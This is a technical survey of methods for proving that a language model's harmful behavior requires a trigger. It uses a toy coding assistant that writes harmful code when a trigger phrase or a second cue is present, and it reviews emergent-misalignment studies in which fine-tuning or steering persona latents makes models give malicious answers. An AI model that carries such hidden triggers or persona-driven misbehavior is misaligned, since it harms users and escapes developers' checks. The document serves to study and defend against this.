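Haghighat and Janzing conclude that a cause which makes a rare event much more likely is a good place to intervene. This is reasonable when the event has already occurred with the cause present. It helps much less in judging whether a dangerous behavior has other triggers, because every strong trigger of a rare behavior has a PN close to 1, no matter how many other triggers there are.

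Haghighat and Janzing also argue against relying on PN when explaining rare events. Suppose an outcome requires both a condition and a much rarer coincidence. The condition is necessary whenever the outcome occurs, but it makes no difference in nearly all other cases. Similarly, the code request has a PN of 0.909, but changing c alone would leave the output the same for 99% of inputs. They therefore prefer to measure how much setting the condition raises the probability of the outcome.

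### Does necessity have to be causal?

Researchers disagree about which of these quantities should count as necessity. Watson and colleagues define the probability of necessity as recall, and allow logical, probabilistic and causal versions. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) bases its scores on Pearl's definitions and argues that explanations should be causal. The paper's system, LEWIS, might report that an applicant who received a loan would have had a 53% chance of rejection if their credit history had been worse.

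Galhotra and colleagues object that methods based on correlation can treat a feature as important when it had no effect. For example, if software always inserts the phrase together with a second cue, and that cue causes all the harm, the phrase has a recall of 100% but a PN of 0.

A second argument concerns causes that are not inputs to the model. Galhotra and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online store that set prices according to how close customers lived to its competitors. The algorithm did not use income, but people with lower incomes tended to live further from those competitors and so paid more. Editing the algorithm's inputs one at a time would not reveal income's influence on prices. To measure it, we need to know how income affects where people live, as well as how the algorithm works.

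This limits what we can learn by rerunning a model. A rerun shows what happens if we edit only the phrase in the prompt. Uninstalling the software that inserts the phrase would also remove the second cue, and we could not predict that from the model alone.

Watson and colleagues reply that people use "necessary" in several legitimate ways. They also point out that Pearl's PN corresponds to not-T → not-B, the contrapositive of B → T, rather than to B → T itself. They therefore describe PN as how sufficient the condition's absence is for a different outcome. None of Pearl's three quantities corresponds to recall.

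Recall also applies to a list of conditions. Watson and colleagues' method finds conditions that are sufficient for an outcome, then calculates the share of cases in which at least one of them holds. For the coding assistant, "code request plus phrase" covers 83.4% of harmful outputs and the second cue covers the other 16.7%, so together they cover 100% and the list is complete. We could not conclude this from a high PN for each condition.

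Watson and colleagues disagree with Galhotra and colleagues less than they suggest. They criticize Galhotra and colleagues for calling non-causal uses of necessity "incorrect and misleading". In the passage they cite, Galhotra and colleagues wrote only that existing explanation methods can produce incorrect and misleading explanations, mainly because these methods focus on correlation.

Recall is the more direct test of the claim that a harmful behavior needs a trigger, because a single harmful output without the trigger refutes it. Even perfect recall would not prove that the trigger has any effect, because showing an effect requires an intervention.

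### Harm with two sufficient causes

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, a situation called overdetermination. At (1, 1, 1), neither the phrase nor the second cue passes the test, although it would be odd to say that neither contributed to the harm.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed such cases by defining an "actual cause", which is a cause of one particular event. Their 2005 definition lets us change other variables before applying the but-for test. The changed setting is called a contingency. In outline, a condition is a cause of an outcome if:

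1. The condition and the outcome both occurred.
2. Under some contingency, removing the condition also removes the outcome.
3. If the condition stays in place, the outcome still occurs under that contingency. This must remain true if we impose only part of the contingency, or return any of the other variables to the values they actually had.
4. No smaller part of the condition meets these requirements.

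The third requirement prevents the contingency from creating a dependence that did not exist in the actual case. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) reports that an earlier version from 2001 allowed too many contingencies.

We test the phrase at (1, 1, 1) under the contingency in which the second cue is absent. The output is then harmful with the phrase and benign without it, so the phrase is a cause. The second cue and the code request are also causes by the same reasoning.

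*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposed a simpler and stricter version. A contingency can only hold other variables at their actual values, which makes the third requirement unnecessary. We can no longer remove the second cue to test the phrase, so the phrase is not a cause by itself. The phrase and the second cue together are a cause, and so are the code request and the second cue together.

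These pairs are also the contrastive explanations (CXps) for this input. The two definitions always agree when the only variables are the model's features and its output, because a CXp is already defined with the other features held at their actual values.

Halpern acknowledges that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the modified definition, and he proves that any such part is a cause under the earlier versions. He says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causality is right, only that it is useful.

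The legal scholar Richard Wright developed another approach, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the structural definitions. The phrase passes the test at (1, 1, 1) because it is a necessary part of the sufficient set {c, t}. For a model described only by its features and output, a feature passes if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation (AXp).

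### Degrees of responsibility

All three features are causes at (1, 1, 1) under the 2005 definition, but removing any one of them would not change the outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) therefore give each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change to make the outcome depend on that cause.

At (1, 1, 1), we have to remove only the second cue to make the output depend on the phrase, so k = 1 and the phrase's degree of responsibility is 1/2. At (1, 1, 0), the output already depends on the phrase, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any single vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility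 of 1/6.

They also define a degree of blame, which is roughly the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows. Suppose a log records that a harmful output followed a code request containing the phrase, but does not record whether the second cue was present. The second cue is present in one input in 1,000, so the phrase's degree of blame is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1/2, or 0.9995.

The formula counts changes but does not weight them by likelihood. The phrase has a responsibility of 1/2 whether the backup cause is present in nearly every prompt or is extremely rare, a difference that would matter to an operator deciding what to filter.

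### When one cause preempts another

In cases of preemption, two causes could each produce the outcome, but one acts first and prevents the other from acting. In a standard example, someone stabs and poisons a man, and the stabbing kills him before the poison takes effect. The stabbing caused his death, but he would also have died without it.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. She would still have been rejected if she were a man, because she would have failed the credit check, and she would still have been rejected if she had good credit, because the bank would not have checked it.

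The modified definition gives the intuitive answer that Alice's gender was a cause and her credit was not. Alice did not actually fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, the bank approves the loan. No fact that we could hold fixed would make her credit matter. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that PN and PS have no way to hold such intermediate facts fixed, and so assign similar responsibility to her credit and her gender.

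The same thing could happen inside the coding assistant. Suppose it checks for the second cue first and, if it finds that cue, writes harmful code without checking for the phrase. Let m = 1 if the phrase triggers the harm, which now requires c = 1, t = 1 and r = 0. The output is harmful if r = 1 or m = 1, so every input gets the same output as before.

At (1, 1, 1), m is 0. If we hold m at 0 and remove the second cue, the output becomes benign, so that cue is a cause by itself. The phrase is no longer a cause under either the 2005 or the modified definition. The cue's degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1, and the phrase's falls to 0.

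No experiment on the model's inputs and outputs could tell these two designs apart, so an engineer who wants to repair the mechanism that produced this harmful output has to look inside the model. An operator who filters prompts does not need to know which design the model has, because in both cases the filter has to remove the second cue and either the phrase or the code request to prevent the harmful output.

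Finding actual causes also takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets of variables to hold fixed grows exponentially with the number of variables. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search timed out at 17 variables. Their method, which averages over random samples of these sets, ran within an hour on models with at least 73 variables and identified the correct cause 85% of the time on models with up to 89. A long prompt has thousands of tokens, far more than the number of variables in these models, and the method also requires a causal model of how the variables interact.

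### Models that answer the same prompt differently

So far, each input has had exactly one output. If a language model chooses its tokens at random, it is less clear what the output would have been without the phrase.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can simply run the model again on the edited prompt. In his theory, we learn from an observed output only how the random process turned out for the exact text that preceded each token. Changing the prompt changes that text for every token of the answer, so the possible outputs and their probabilities are the same as for any other run on the edited prompt.

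The alternative is to treat the model as a deterministic function of the prompt and some hidden random numbers, and to ask what it would have produced from the edited prompt with the same numbers. The answer depends on how the random numbers select tokens, and many selection methods give the same output probabilities. Some researchers choose a method that keeps the new output close to the original. Beckers accepts that this is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer samples. But such a method makes counterfactual explanations unnecessarily hard to find, because they require a clearly different output.

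The choice affects PN. Suppose a particular prompt leads to harm on 60% of runs with the phrase and 20% without it. The table gives the range of PN values that Tian and Pearl's bounds allow for deterministic models, and the single value that follows from Beckers's approach.

| Measure | Deterministic models | Nondeterministic model |
|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.67 to 1 | 0.80 |
| PS | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.60 |
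| PNS | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.48 |

The formulas for the last column come from *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026). If no hidden variable affects the output, PN is the probability of a benign output without the phrase, PS is the probability of a harmful output with it, and PNS is the product of the two.

This makes PN easy to estimate but also easy to misread, because it no longer depends on what happens when the phrase is present. Suppose a phrase has no effect, and the model produces a harmful output on one run in 1,000 with or without it. The phrase's PN is then 0.999. If we delete the phrase after a harmful output and rerun the model, the new output will almost certainly be benign, but the same is true if we rerun the model with the phrase left in.

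An investigator can avoid this mistake by also rerunning the original prompt several times. If most of those outputs are benign too, the original harmful output was largely due to chance, and one benign output after deleting the phrase is no evidence that the phrase mattered. Watson and Beckers suggest a similar comparison for a related measure of the harm that medical treatments cause, using a treatment with no effect as the baseline.

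If an investigator knows only how often harm occurs with and without the phrase, and not which prompts were involved, other parts of the prompts may have influenced the results. Watson and Beckers prove that when there are hidden variables like these, Tian and Pearl's assumption-free bounds apply unchanged to nondeterministic models.

Additional assumptions can narrow the bounds. One is that the phrase does not lower the probability of harm for any prompt. This is weaker than monotonicity because the phrase may still prevent harm in some individual runs. PN is then at least the value Tian and Pearl calculate under monotonicity.

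Another assumption is that no hidden factor makes the outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible. In a test with data on education and income, this narrowed the range for PN from a width of 0.344 to 0.069. The researchers knew the correct limit on these probabilities because they had built the test model. A wrong guess could produce a range that excludes the true value. The assumption would also help less with rare harms. If harm occurs on only 0.1% of runs without the phrase, its probability must be 0.1% or lower for at least some prompts, so a lower limit that holds for every prompt cannot be above 0.1%.

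## Necessity and sufficiency of components inside a network

In the preemption example, two designs of the coding assistant gave the same output for every input but produced the harm in different ways. To tell such designs apart, researchers experiment on a network's internal components. A component may be a neuron, a layer, or an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behavior.

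Researchers can test whether a component is necessary for a behavior by removing the component's activity and checking whether the behavior stops. They can test whether it is sufficient by copying its activity into a run that lacked the behavior and checking whether the behavior starts.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation overwrites a component's activity with zero or with its average over a dataset. Activation patching overwrites it with activity recorded on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An investigator runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activity, and then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activity replaced by the saved activity. If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", the component carries information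 about the landmark. Patching a component that only registers that the text is in English does not have this effect, because both prompts are in English. Ablation would not distinguish such a component from one that carries information about the landmark.

Suppose a "clean" prompt produces the behavior and a "corrupted" prompt does not. Patching can then go in either direction:

- Noising copies activity from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behavior stops, the component's original activity was necessary.
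- Denoising copies activity from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behavior starts, the copied activity was sufficient.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" have weaker meanings here than in the logical definitions. Noising shows that a component is necessary for one pair of prompts, much as deleting the trigger phrase from one input tests the phrase only for that input. Denoising shows that the component's activity is enough to produce the behavior given everything else in one corrupted run, which is much less than an abductive explanation (AXp) guarantees.

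### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two experiments can find different components. We can illustrate this by adding internal units to the three-feature model. Unit C is on when the request concerns code, unit T when the phrase is present, and unit R when the second cue is present. Unit A is on when C and T are both on, and the output is harmful if A or R is on. The table shows which units each experiment finds when we patch one unit at a time, with (0, 0, 0) as the corrupted prompt.

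| Clean prompt (c, t, r) | Noising stops the harm | Denoising starts the harm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | C, T, A | A |
| (1, 1, 1) | none | A, R |

At (1, 1, 0), the harm depends on an AND circuit. Turning off either C or T turns off A, so noising identifies all three units. Denoising T alone does not restore the harm, because C is still off. Denoising A alone does, because A's activity in the clean run already reflects both C and T. A component late in the network can therefore restore a behavior by itself even if it depends on many earlier ones.

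At (1, 1, 1), A and R form an OR circuit. Noising either one leaves the other on, so the harm continues, but denoising either one is enough to start the harm. Neither experiment detects T on this pair of prompts, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that the phrase has no effect on the model. Patching several units at once would avoid this mistake, but the number of combinations grows exponentially.

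According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and so cannot fully recover OR circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses both noising and denoising. It classifies connections that only noising finds as part of an AND circuit, and connections that only denoising finds as part of an OR circuit.

Researchers can also test a whole circuit by disabling everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, sets all other components to zero and checks whether the remaining ones reproduce the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a similar check that noises everything outside the circuit, using a wide range of prompts. A circuit can pass these tests and still be incomplete. At (1, 1, 1), for example, R passes by itself, and so does the group C, T and A.

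### Backup components

The best-known case in which removing a component gives misleading results comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit that includes "name mover" heads, which raise the score of the correct name. When they ablated a name mover, backup heads that normally contribute little to the task took over.

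When a component is ablated, backups make up for only part of its lost contribution, about 70% according to a measurement from *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. If a head adds 1 point to the score of the correct word, ablating it would then lower the score by only 0.3 points, so the head would look less than a third as important as it is.

*The Hydra Effect* found the same pattern when models recalled facts. Knocking out one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect. This is surprising because nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use, so the ability to compensate seems a waste of parameters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated the attention heads of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in its later layers, but a small change in the output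 usually remained.

A backup is harder to find than an ordinary second cause, because it may be inactive until the main component fails. In the second design of the coding assistant, m is on only if the request concerns code, the phrase is present and the second cue is absent. At (1, 1, 1), m is off, so patching it in either direction replaces one "off" value with another. Turning off R turns m on, so the output stays harmful. An engineer would have to turn off both R and m to stop the harm, but neither experiment on m alone gives a reason to try this.

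### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Researchers have applied both tests to a safety problem called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that further training (fine-tuning) on insecure code can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. Researchers call these directions features or latents, and we use "latents" to avoid confusion with input features.

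Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents, choosing those whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They tested each latent by steering, which adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activity or subtracts it. Steering the original model toward a latent tests sufficiency, and steering a misaligned model away from it tests necessity.

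The strongest latent in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering GPT-4o toward it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. Steering away from it almost completely suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice. The legal model may have had another source of misalignment, or it may have needed stronger steering, which the researchers limited so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

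The latent can be more active than usual without causing measurable misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% too.

Conversely, some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers even though the latent was not very active. Wang and colleagues suspect this is a different phenomenon, because these answers were less malicious and often nearly incoherent. Whether the toxic persona is necessary for misalignment therefore depends partly on which answers count as misaligned.

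Later work found latents that pass one test and fail the other. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined latents whose activity had fallen during fine-tuning. Restoring one of them, the "assistant persona", reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But many of the latents that best reduced misalignment when restored had little effect when suppressed in the original model. Losing one of these latents seems to remove a safeguard, which is usually not enough to cause misalignment by itself.

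In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) distinguish latents that could cause a given answer from those that did cause it, which must also have been active on the prompt. By estimating how much each latent had contributed to misaligned answers, they found more effective latents than by comparing activity before and after training. The strongest, which they call "provocative", increased misalignment by 53% when they steered a separate, aligned model toward it.

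In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose 126 latents whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment or safety, and 25 of them caused misalignment when steered. The largest effect was in Gemma 3 27B, where steering toward a "harmful jailbreak persona" made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice.

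Steering could also reverse misalignment. Strengthening a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25% in a version of Gemma 2 trained on bad medical advice. But in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the latent that was best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it across models trained on medical, legal and security advice. We would expect this if a model can become misaligned in several ways, each sufficient by itself.

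### States that no input produces

Overwriting a component's activity can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. When we denoise A in the coding assistant, A is on while C and T are off, which never happens in normal use. The result is still informative in this small model, because A always leads to harm. In a large network, later components might respond to such a combination in ways they never would otherwise.

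Removing a component to test necessity may stop a behavior only because it damages the model as a whole, and strong steering to test sufficiency may start a behavior that no prompt could. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" and notes that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. The 62% rate in Gemma 3 may therefore be a poor guide to what happens at the activity levels that ordinary prompts produce.

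Vetter and colleagues ruled out one simple version of this worry, that an arbitrary disturbance is enough to produce coherent misaligned answers. They steered three of the models, each with 50 latents picked at random from those that had changed most during training. The highest misalignment rate for each latent averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they had chosen by description. This result does not show that any prompt would have the same effect as steering.

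Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching with activity from real prompts, which tends to disturb the model less than patching with zeros or averages. Even then, patching can combine activity from two prompts in a way that no single prompt produces.

### Circuits with guarantees

Formal methods can avoid unnatural states by considering only states that satisfy the network's own equations. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) did this for networks in which each neuron either fires or doesn't at each time step. They gave every neuron a yes-or-no variable for each step and wrote an equation for when it fires. A solver then used these equations to find AXps for images of handwritten digits.

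For networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons that distinguished three digits, an explanation took 3 to 8 minutes to compute on average and contained 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels. For networks with 32 to 128 hidden neurons that distinguished all ten digits, an explanation took between 16 minutes and an hour and contained 280 to 437 pixels.

These explanations list pixels, but Kar and colleagues say the definition would also work with internal variables. For the coding assistant, "A is on" would then be an AXp of a harmful output. This would mean that every input that turns A on produces a harmful output, and it would not depend on what happens when someone forces A on.

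Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit closely reproduces the output of the whole network. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let g(x, α) be the output when the circuit processes x while all other components have the fixed activity α. They define two guarantees, with δ as the largest difference allowed:

- Input robustness: for one chosen α, the distance between g(z, α) and f(z) is at most δ for every input z in a chosen region.
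- Patching robustness: for each of a chosen set of inputs x, the distance between g(x, α) and f(x) is at most δ for every α that some input in the region produces.

A verification program can check both by analyzing the network alongside a copy of the circuit. Hadad and colleagues report that tiny changes to the input can break the agreement between a network and a circuit found by sampling. Patching robustness also removes the need to choose one replacement value, but it still combines a circuit running on one input with activity from another, so some of the combined states may be impossible in normal use.

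The method finds a small circuit by removing components one at a time, much like the deletion algorithm for AXps. The result is less reliable here because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. As with probabilistic AXps, repeated passes guarantee only that removing any single remaining component would make the circuit unfaithful, so it might still be possible to remove two that cancel each other out. The experiments used image-recognition networks, so they do not show that the method works on language models.

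### From a component to a trigger

Internal experiments suggest a way to argue that a behavior B needs a trigger T. An investigator looks for a component K and tries to establish two claims:

1. Whenever the behavior occurs, K is active (B → K).
2. Whenever K is active, the trigger is present (K → T).

Together these two steps imply B → T, meaning that the behavior never occurs without the trigger. The argument is valid, but both steps are claims about all inputs, so a single exception to either makes it unsound.

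Ablation can support the first step. If turning K off would stop the behavior at every input that produces it, then K must be active at all of those inputs, because turning off a component that is already off changes nothing. But an investigator can test only some inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are not evidence about prompts outside the distribution tested. The first step can also be true when ablating K doesn't stop the behavior, because K may be active every time the behavior occurs but have a backup that takes over when K is removed.

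Suppose the investigator takes A as K in the original design of the coding assistant. The second step is true, because A is on only when the phrase is present. To test the first step, the investigator collects 100 harmful outputs from random prompts that contain the phrase, and turns A off each time. Under the starting distribution, this has an 82% chance of stopping the harm all 100 times. But the first step is false, because the second cue causes harm without A.

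Choosing a different component can move the problem from one step to the other. If K is a unit that is on whenever A or R is on, the first step is true but the second is false. If K is T, the second step is true by definition, but the first is the original claim that harm requires the phrase. The argument helps only if every route to the behavior passes through K and only the trigger activates K.

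Real components are also active to varying degrees, so the investigator has to choose a threshold above which K counts as active and use it in both steps. A low threshold makes the first step easier to satisfy and the second harder.

The argument may still be useful because a component's activity can be easier to detect than the behavior. The toxic persona latent became more active before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. A tester could therefore search for prompts that activate K without the trigger, even if none of them produces the behavior. For the toxic persona, such a search would quickly refute the second step for any one trigger phrase, because Wang and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts activate this latent, especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character.

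## What would certify that a harmful behavior needs a trigger

To claim that a harmful behavior needs a trigger is to claim that it never occurs on inputs without the trigger. Let D be the domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers. Let T(x) mean that the input x contains the trigger, and B(x) that the behavior occurs on x. The claim is:

for all x in D: if T(x) is false, then B(x) is false.

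A certificate that a harmful behavior needs a trigger has to cover all inputs without the trigger, either with a proof or with a statistical bound whose assumptions are explicit. Tests on inputs that contain the trigger can neither prove nor refute the claim. Deleting the trigger from an input that produced the behavior and running the model again tests the claim, but only on one input.

### What the claim takes for granted

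The claim that a harmful behavior needs a trigger requires a precise test for whether an input contains the trigger. A text search works for a fixed phrase, but a model that reacts to the phrase may also react to a misspelling or translation of it. The search would miss these variants, so the claim would be false for an uninteresting reason. A developer can widen the test, for example by training a classifier to recognize paraphrases, but the claim is then about whatever the classifier accepts, including its mistakes. A wider test makes the claim more likely to be true but less useful, because more ordinary inputs count as containing the trigger.

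Certification also requires a test for the harmful behavior itself. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. But they argue that every evaluation must use some test that a computer can run, and that any guarantee is relative to that test. For insecure code, they use rules that match known dangerous patterns, so their guarantees do not cover dangerous code that the rules miss. Many evaluations instead use another language model to judge outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, warn that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that evade them.

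A developer with a fast, reliable test could run it on every output and block the harmful ones, which would make the claim about triggers less important. Wadhwa and colleagues note that this does not help if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then remove the filter.

If the model samples its outputs at random, "the behavior does not occur" is usually too strong. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any attempt to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. We can repair the claim by replacing "never" with a small probability ε:

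for all x in D: if T(x) is false, then P(B occurs on x) ≤ ε.

The right ε depends on how much people use the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

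The domain has to include every input the deployed model will receive. Since nobody can list those inputs in advance, the domain can instead be defined by a rule, such as "all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens", and the operator can reject inputs that break it. The operator then doesn't have to guess what users will send, but the domain is enormous.

Finally, someone has to verify the claim on the whole domain. There are too many prompts to test one at a time, but the verification programs that help to compute abductive explanations (AXps) can rule out large groups of inputs together, and the claim is already in the form they accept. Researchers compare the speed and capacity of such programs in a regular competition, most recently described in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

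### Conditions that are necessary but uninformative

Even a proof that a condition is necessary for a harmful behavior may be useless, because some necessary conditions, such as "the prompt is not empty", hold for every input. A useful certificate needs a condition that most harmless inputs do not meet.

On the whole feature space, the trigger claim means that every harmful input satisfies the condition "the trigger is present." Calautti and colleagues call such a condition a global necessary reason for harm. They call one reason more informative than another if fewer inputs satisfy it, and a reason minimal if no other is more informative. They count all inputs equally, but an operator would care about how common each input is. The table compares reasons for the coding assistant by weighting inputs by how common they are under the starting distribution.

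| Necessary condition for harm | Inputs per million that satisfy it | Benign inputs among these |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is not empty | 1,000,000 | 994,005 |
| The phrase or the second cue is present | 10,990 | 4,995 |
| A code request has the phrase, or the second cue is present | 5,995 | 0 |

If the behavior never occurs in the domain, every condition is trivially necessary for it, even an impossible one. A certificate should therefore include at least one input on which the trigger produces the behavior.

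Calautti and colleagues prove how hard it is to check such conditions by using the impossible condition "1 = 0", which is a global necessary reason for harm exactly when the model is never harmful. A method that could check any proposed condition could therefore also prove that a model is never harmful. Deciding whether a model is ever harmful is hard for neural networks, but Marques-Silva notes that it is easy for ordinary decision trees, where it only requires looking for a leaf with a harmful output.

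Calautti and colleagues prove that a global necessary reason in their language is minimal exactly when it implies every simple condition (a single equality or inequality) that is necessary by itself. With n features, there are only about n² simple conditions to check.

If we removed the second cue from the coding assistant, "c = 1 and t = 1" would be the minimal reason for harm, while "t = 1" would be necessary but not minimal. Either condition would certify that harm needs the phrase, but with the minimal one, an operator could refuse only code requests that contain the phrase, instead of every request that contains it.

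Checking whether a condition is necessary is fast for decision trees and for single perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold. For multilayer perceptrons it is co-NP-complete, and checking that a condition is both necessary and minimal is complete for Dᴾ, the class of questions that combine an NP question with a co-NP question. Necessity is the co-NP part, and minimality is the NP part because a single input can show that a further simple condition is not necessary. A safety certificate does not need the NP part, since a condition that is not minimal can still be true and useful.

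Showing that a trigger is "globally necessary" in Bassan and colleagues' sense, meaning locally necessary at every instance, would not certify that a harmful behavior needs it. Suppose a model writes harmful code when exactly one of c (the request is for code) and t (the trigger phrase is present) equals 1. Changing t then always flips the output, so t is globally necessary, yet the model writes harmful code for every code request without the phrase.

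### A certificate explains benign outputs

The claim that a harmful behavior needs a trigger holds exactly when the absence of the trigger guarantees a benign output. So an explanation that could certify the claim is an AXp of a benign output, not of a harmful one.

At the benign input (c=1, t=0, r=0), the coding assistant's only AXp is {t, r}, so the output is benign because both the phrase and the second cue are absent. If the absence of the phrase were enough, {t} would be an AXp. Since r must also stay fixed, the second cue can trigger harmful output without the phrase. The AXp at the harmful input (1, 1, 0) is {c, t}, which does not show this.

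Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva worked out the general relationship in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). They define an absolute explanation of an output as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. It is like an AXp but is not tied to a particular instance. They call a minimal set of values that guarantees some other output a "counterexample", although it usually covers many inputs. If a model has only two outputs, harmful and benign, the counterexamples to the harmful output are the absolute explanations of the benign one.

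They prove that every absolute explanation of an output conflicts with every counterexample to it, which means that the two give different values to at least one feature. Otherwise some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two outputs. They also show how to compute either collection from the other, by finding the minimal sets that conflict with every member. For the coding assistant, the two collections are:

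- harmful: {c=1, t=1} and {r=1};
- benign: {c=0, r=0} and {t=0, r=0}.

For a model that can produce harm at all, the trigger claim requires {t=0} to appear in the second list. That happens only if t=1 appears in every set in the first list, since {t=0} has to conflict with all of them. Here {r=1} does not contain t, so the claim is false. Explanations of harmful outputs could therefore certify the claim, but only if the first list were complete. Finding only {c=1, t=1}, even a thousand times, does not show that the list is complete.

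Each benign set also gives a necessary condition for harm. Since the output is always benign when the phrase and the cue are both absent, a harmful output can occur only when at least one of them is present.

Ignatiev and colleagues give an example of an output with many sufficient causes. They trained a small network to tell handwritten fives from sixes, then took an image of a five and let only 20 of its pixels vary between black and white. If any one of the 20 was black, the network was guaranteed to answer "five". The only counterexample made all 20 white, which changed the answer to "six". Similarly, if a harmful behavior had 20 independent triggers, an operator would have to filter all of them to prevent it.

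An investigator can test the claim with one search for a harmful input without the trigger, and does not need to compute an AXp. Running the deletion algorithm on a benign input could mislead, because it might return a different AXp even when {t} is also one. The single-unit network for the coding assistant computes y = c + t + 2r − 1.5 and is harmful when y is positive. Fixing t = 0 leaves y = c + 2r − 1.5, which is positive at (1, 0, 1), so the claim is false for this network.

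The investigator can then use the deletion algorithm to reduce (1, 0, 1) to its cause, r = 1, and search for a harmful input that has neither the phrase nor the second cue. With t = 0 and r = 0, y is at most −0.5, so no such input exists. This proves that the harmful behavior occurs only when the input has the phrase or the second cue. For larger models, the investigator would repeat the search, adding a condition each time, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features.

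### What each kind of explanation can support

The table compares the explanations from earlier sections as evidence for the claim that harmful outputs occur only with the phrase. The fourth column gives the effect of finding one harmful output without the phrase.

| Explanation | Meaning | Could it certify the claim? | Effect of one exception | Safety use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp of a harmful output | Some feature values guarantee harm | No | None | Reproducing the harm |
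| Anchor for a harmful output | Harm is very likely when a rule holds | No | None | Reproducing the harm on most runs |
| Contrastive or counterfactual explanation of a harmful output | Some change to this input removes the harm | No | None | Investigating an incident |
| High probability of necessity (PN) | Most harmful cases with the phrase would have been benign without it | No | None | Investigating incidents with the phrase |
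| Effect of switching off a component | Harm on the tested prompts depended on the component | Only with proofs that harm always activates the component and that only the phrase does | Refutes one of those two steps | Repairing the model |
| "Phrase absent" as an anchor for a benign output | Outputs without the phrase are nearly always benign | No | Slightly lower precision | Estimating how often ordinary users meet the harm |
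| 100% recall | Every recorded harmful output had the phrase | Only if the record covers the whole domain | Refutes it | Choosing what to filter first |
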